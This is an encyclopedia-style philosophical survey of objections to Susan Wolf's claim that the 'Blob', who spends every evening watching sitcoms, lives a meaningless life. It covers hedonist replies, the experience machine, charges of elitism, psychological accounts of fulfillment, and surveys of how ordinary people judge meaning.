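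Bramble begins his own defense with the thought that we overrate how pleasant bodily pleasures are. He thinks we do this because they are easy to notice, since they come on suddenly and have a definite location in the body. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through the whole of our experience and absorb our attention, so there may be much more to them than we can observe in ourselves. If this is right, the artist's good hours might deserve a higher score than the artist would give them.

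Bramble, in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, uses the same idea against Wolf's later argument that many people who enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch* would still be better off reading *Middlemarch*. He replies that readers who understand *Middlemarch* get greater pleasure from it, even if the thriller makes their palms sweat. A hedonist could make the same comparison between great comedy and whatever the Blob watches on television.

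Bramble's more radical claim is that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to the well-being of a whole life. If the Blob's evenings stop offering any new kind of pleasure after the first year, the next fifty-nine years add nothing, and extending the Blob's life no longer puts it ahead of the artist. Bramble allows that repeated pleasures can be useful, because they refresh us and keep us going until we reach new ones. But the Blob has no new pleasures ahead, so its beer isn't useful in this way either.

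*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for this view. If repeated pleasures add nothing but repeated pains still make a life worse, then pleasure and pain work in implausibly different ways. If neither repeated pleasures nor repeated pains count, eternal pleasure can be no better for a person than eternal suffering. Suppose two people have each felt one kind of pleasure and one kind of pain. If one then feels the same pleasure forever and the other feels the same pain forever, neither feels anything new, so their lives come out equally good. Bramble's summary of his theory treats pleasures and pains alike, which seems to commit him to this result. That is a lot to accept in order to explain what is wrong with the Blob. His claim that love and learning are more pleasant than they seem doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to check.

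### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being in love, while they forgot that they had ever plugged in. Nozick thought that hedonism implies life in the machine is at least as good as any other, and that it clearly isn't. His example avoids the trouble with the Blob's low score, because the machine can supply as much pleasure as the argument requires. But it tests something else, because the machine deceives its users. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes the victim of such a machine as "alone forever, duped", whereas the Blob correctly believes that it is drinking beer in front of the television. Someone who objects to the machine only because of the deception therefore has no complaint about the Blob's life. Bramble suggests that many people dislike the machine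 because it separates them from other people, since they say they would plug in if their friends could join them. The Blob is cut off from other people too, so anyone who shares that dislike has a reason to object to both lives.

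## Who is to say that the Blob's life is meaningless?

Calling a stranger's life meaningless because of how they spend their evenings can sound like snobbery. Philosophers tend to prefer books and concerts to sitcoms, and this may bias their view of which ones give life meaning. Wolf raises this worry about her own theory in the 2010 book and admits that her examples reflect "bourgeois American values". The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of the book's commentators, thinks the bias is narrower still, because the projects she favors, such as political causes, art and preserving natural beauty, appeal especially to politically liberal Americans.

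Wolf asks who is to say which projects are worthwhile and answers, "No one in particular." She doesn't think philosophers or any other group have special expertise. In childhood we pick up our first ideas about what is a waste of time, and we improve them by learning about other ways of life and having to give reasons for our own. She expects this to continue indefinitely, partly because new kinds of value keep appearing, as they have in the history of the arts. All such judgments should therefore be tentative.

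But if our judgments can be mistaken, there must be something for them to be mistaken about. Someone who complains that snobs have wrongly dismissed sitcoms is assuming that sitcoms have a value the snobs missed. Wolf imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking he was wasting his time with the guitar, and Fred Astaire's father wishing he would get a real job. If these parents were wrong, it seems to be because the music and the dancing were worth more than they thought. A subjectivist could reply that the parents were wrong only about what their sons would find fulfilling. Either way, the charge of elitism is a reason to be careful in judging the Blob, but it doesn't rule out a correct verdict.

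### Value without a theory

Wolf admits that she has "no positive account of nonsubjective value" that satisfies her. She finds it implausible that value exists independently of the needs and capacities of any conscious being. She also rejects the idea that a thing is valuable if a community values it, because if one person can be wrong about value, so can five thousand.

A more promising idea is that something is valuable if a perceptive and well-informed judge would value it. Wolf thinks this faces a dilemma. If the judge's approval makes the thing valuable, we need to know why an imaginary person's approval can do this when a real person's can't. If the judge merely detects value that is already there, we still don't know what value is. She calls the matter an unsolved problem in philosophy.

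People can often recognize a thing without having a theory of it, so this admission doesn't refute her. But it leaves her with little to say about disputed cases, and the Blob is closer to being one than it first appears. Her rule of thumb is that almost anything many people have valued over a long time really is valuable, and television comedy easily passes that test. Yet Wolf also lists watching reality TV alongside speed-eating contests and sitting on flagpoles, and says there may be reasonable arguments on both sides about whether these add meaning.

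Wolf's remarks on proportion offer a better defense of the judgment that the Blob's life is meaningless. She accepts that a goldfish's comfort may be worth something, but doubts that it is worth most of a person's time and energy when so many other activities are available. Likewise, we can accept that sitcoms are worth something but deny that they are worth a whole life of half-attention. This argument isn't snobbish, because it applies equally to someone who plays Mozart in the background every evening and does nothing else.

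### The philosopher and the surfer

The American philosophers Steven Cahn and Christine Vitrano, in *Happiness and Goodness* (2015), compare two imaginary people. Pat is a distinguished professor of philosophy who is happily married, has two children and plays the cello. Lee never went to college, inherited a fortune and lives by the beach in California, swimming and surfing. Lee has many friends, gives generously to good causes and is honest and kind. Both are healthy and in good spirits. Cahn and Vitrano hold that acting morally and finding long-term satisfaction are enough for living well, so they think Lee lives as well as Pat. Philosophers who rank Pat higher may be biased toward their own profession.

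Lee resembles the idle rich in Wolf's 2007 essay. But Lee's friendships and donations are worthwhile by Wolf's standards, so Wolf could find some meaning in Lee's life. To test Wolf's view properly, we would have to remove the friends and the donations from the example, and many readers would then feel less sure that Lee lives as well as Pat.

The Blob has no friends and supports no good causes. It harms nobody, so it acts morally if morality requires only that. If morality also requires some kindness or generosity, the Blob does less well, though a person with no ties has few occasions for either.

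The Blob probably also lacks long-term satisfaction. Someone lying in a warm bath can be comfortable without being satisfied with how life has gone. Such satisfaction seems to involve having some view of one's life, and Wolf describes only a mild haze. If asked, Lee would sincerely say that life was going well, whereas the Blob might just shrug. Cahn and Vitrano can therefore deny that the Blob lives well without judging the value of sitcoms. But they could not deny that a decent Blob lived well if it looked back over forty years of television and was sincerely pleased with them, though Wolf would still think something was missing.

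### Horses and goldfish

Haidt thinks we can explain why some lives lack meaning without appealing to objective value. He relies on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who interviewed more than a hundred eminent people and found that many had what he calls "vital engagement". This combines a sense that an activity matters with flow, the enjoyable absorption people feel when a task is hard but within their abilities.

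Haidt's example is a shy student in one of his classes. She had loved animals as a child and begged her parents for riding lessons. She later entered competitions and chose her university for its riding team. When Haidt questioned her, she could name horses from earlier centuries, and she said most of her close friends were "horse friends". Haidt thinks she had found meaning. He worries that a theory of objective value might one day imply that she hadn't, because riding horses in circles benefits nobody else. He thinks we don't need such a theory to rule out lawn mower racing as a source of meaning, because people rarely build their reading, friendships and careers around it.

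Arpaly takes a similar approach to Wolf's example of a woman whose life revolves around a goldfish. She writes that a normal adult who gets complete satisfaction from this "does not exist". The woman may have false beliefs about the fish, as some cat owners do when they say that only their cat understands them. Even if she doesn't, she lacks close human relationships, the satisfaction of learning and any skill to be proud of. If she still said she was fulfilled, Arpaly would wonder whether she was depressed, or whether an earlier failure had made her afraid to try anything harder.

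We could be just as suspicious of a Blob that claimed to be fulfilled, since it has no company and learns nothing from its evenings. An advantage of this approach is that psychologists can test Arpaly's and Haidt's claims about human needs.

Wolf takes this alternative seriously. She notes that it makes fulfillment partly objective, since someone deceived about being loved has an unmet need for love, whatever they feel. But she asks why meeting the demands of human nature should make a life meaningful. She points out that some people are belligerent by nature, and that someone might do something wonderful unconnected with their nature. She also thinks people want lives they can be proud of, which isn't the same as having their needs met.

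Wolf is not worried about Haidt's student, who may be able to explain the value of riding to people who doubt it. Asking whether riding is worthwhile would do the student no harm, since philosophers ask the same about their own work. Even if she decided that riding was only fun, she could keep doing it, because most people have several sources of meaning. Wolf adds that a harmless pleasure is fine unless it crowds out all significant opportunities for meaning, which the Blob's television seems to do.

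Wolf then concedes more, saying she suspects that riding really is valuable. This is partly because an interest can create value, as it did for the crossword enthusiasts in *Wordplay*. Basketball, she says, gives people a chance to develop skill and form friendships, even though there is nothing especially valuable about one group trying to throw a ball into a hoop while another tries to stop them. She thinks the rules of haiku probably also had no value until poets became interested in working within them.

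Wolf also accepts Arpaly's point that people who act out of love are not usually trying to make their lives meaningful. They visit a sick friend for the friend's sake. The prospect of a more meaningful life would therefore be an odd reason for the Blob to live differently. Wolf thinks the idea of meaning is more useful to people deciding for others, such as parents who pay for music lessons and governments that fund national parks. Used this way, the theory is also less elitist in practice, since it gives people more options without requiring anyone to condemn their choices.

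### Would an absorbed Blob qualify?

Serio (2020), in *If Goldfish Give Us Meaning in Life, What's Next?*, argues that these concessions change Wolf's theory. In the original version, people get meaning from something that is itself objectively valuable. The revised version considers the total value of a person's engagements, so a goldfish with no objective value of its own can still help give a life meaning through the skills and friendships that develop around it.

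Serio objects that bad projects have valuable things around them too. Suppose some Nazis hold a bake sale to pay for their annual night of vandalism. They make friends and enjoy working together, so the revised theory seems to allow that the sale adds meaning to their lives. Wolf could reply that friendship loses its value, or even makes matters worse, when it serves such a purpose. But if the value of one part of a life depends on the other parts, then Gauguin's desertion of his family might cancel the meaning he got from painting, and Wolf doesn't seem to want that result. Serio concludes that the theory can support opposite verdicts on the same facts.

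Wolf seems to have become more generous, but she never proposes adding up the values in a person's life. The child with the goldfish in Arpaly's commentary was arguably engaged in learning to care for the fish, a project that was worthwhile for him. On this reading, Wolf has changed her mind about which projects are worthwhile, but she still thinks meaning requires them. Mixed cases such as Serio's farmer remain difficult. He spends his life slaughtering cattle, but he feeds his family and gives meat to people in need. Wolf has no method for deciding such cases, and she doubts that every such question has an answer.

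Even if the Blob became absorbed in its sitcoms for hours at a time, this alone would not make its life meaningful on either version of the theory. Haidt says that flow is a kind of deep interest and not yet meaning, and sitcoms hardly challenge a viewer in the way that flow requires. On the revised version, the Blob would also need something valuable around the sitcoms. We could ask it the same kind of questions Haidt asked his student, such as whether it knows the comedies of earlier decades and has made friends through them. If it could say yes, it would have nearly as good a claim to a meaningful life as the student.

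### Good Blob and Bad Blob

Mountbatten-O'Malley (2022) argues in *Summum Bonum* that Wolf is in one respect too lenient on the Blob, whereas the critics discussed so far ask whether she is too harsh. Wolf says it is "debatable whether even the Blob deserves specifically moral censure", and she separates meaning from moral virtue by citing Gauguin, Wittgenstein and Tchaikovsky, whose lives were meaningful though their conduct was sometimes bad. Mountbatten-O'Malley thinks no life is meaningful without morality, and that the Blob's main fault is a weakness of character.

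Mountbatten-O'Malley distinguishes two versions of the Blob. Good Blob doesn't know what is valuable, perhaps because of poor role models or an illness. His life is limited but not meaningless. Bad Blob knows that his life is empty and carries on anyway. He is lazy and cowardly, and his life is meaningless because he neglects a basic duty to use his powers as a human being. He could fulfill this duty by practicing ordinary virtues such as patience and self-control, without being a hero.

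The distinction is useful because Wolf never says how the Blob came to live as it does, but it seems to be about blame. Suppose Good Blob and Bad Blob watch the same programs in the same haze for forty years. Bad Blob is more to blame, but it is hard to see why Good Blob's evenings would have had more meaning. We don't blame someone wrongly sentenced to life in solitary confinement, and the sentence is so terrible partly because it cuts them off from nearly everything that could make their life meaningful. Wolf says in a footnote that many people lack the opportunity for meaning "through no fault of their own", because of their health, poverty or political circumstances. She can count Good Blob among these people and pity him without thinking less of him.

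Mountbatten-O'Malley replies that the flawed geniuses in Wolf's examples also had virtues. Wittgenstein beat children as a schoolteacher, but he also gave away his fortune. This shows that someone with serious faults can have admirable qualities, but not that Wittgenstein's generosity, rather than his philosophy, made his life meaningful.

### What do other people think?

Wolf's method begins with common opinions, so evidence about those opinions bears on her theory. Psychologists ran six experiments, with 2,539 participants in total, on how people judge the meaning in someone else's life. Participants gave separate credit for how the person felt and for objective conditions, such as the person's effect on others. They thought positive feelings made a life more meaningful even when the feelings came from something senseless, such as copying out a dictionary by hand. But they didn't think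 people engaged in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, however fulfilled those people felt.

The dictionary copier is almost the same as Wolf's man who copies out *War and Peace*. The result about the dictionary copier counts against her claim that fulfillment adds meaning only when its object is worthwhile, though a life can become more meaningful without becoming very meaningful. This result doesn't support the view that the Blob's life is meaningful, because the Blob isn't fulfilled and does nothing for anyone. The result about immoral activities suggests that most people would also deny that Serio's bake sale gives the Nazis' lives meaning.

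Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, tested ideas from Wolf and from her critic Kauppinen. Participants saw more meaning in the lives of people who were competent, successful and engaged in valuable goals. The order of events and whether the life formed a coherent whole also affected their judgments. They might therefore see more meaning in the life of someone who left the sofa at forty and found a vocation than in the life of someone who did the reverse.

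*What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich, 2026) compared meaning with happiness in a larger survey of 2,608 working-age people from a representative Dutch panel. When asked what matters for a meaningful life, 53% of respondents mentioned helping others, 43% contributing to society and 41% friendship. Only 13% mentioned enjoyment and good experiences. Each respondent also rated three fictional people, whose circumstances the researchers varied at random. Having children raised the ratings for meaning but not for happiness, while a high income raised the ratings for happiness but not for meaning. Dedication to work raised both. These answers suggest that the respondents would see little meaning in the Blob's life, but the survey didn't test this directly, since every fictional person had a job and none was devoted to something worthless.

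Surveys like these can show what people ordinarily mean by a meaningful life, and whether Wolf's theory fits. But Wolf holds that a whole society can be wrong about what is worthwhile, so surveys can't show that the majority is right. Among the Dutch respondents, Berendsen and colleagues found that parents attributed about twice as much meaning to having children as non-parents did. Parents may know something that other people don't, or they may want to believe that their sacrifices were worth it. Wolf recommends consulting the people who know an activity best, but a survey can't show which explanation is correct. The same problem would arise if devoted sitcom viewers rated the Blob's life more highly than everyone else did.
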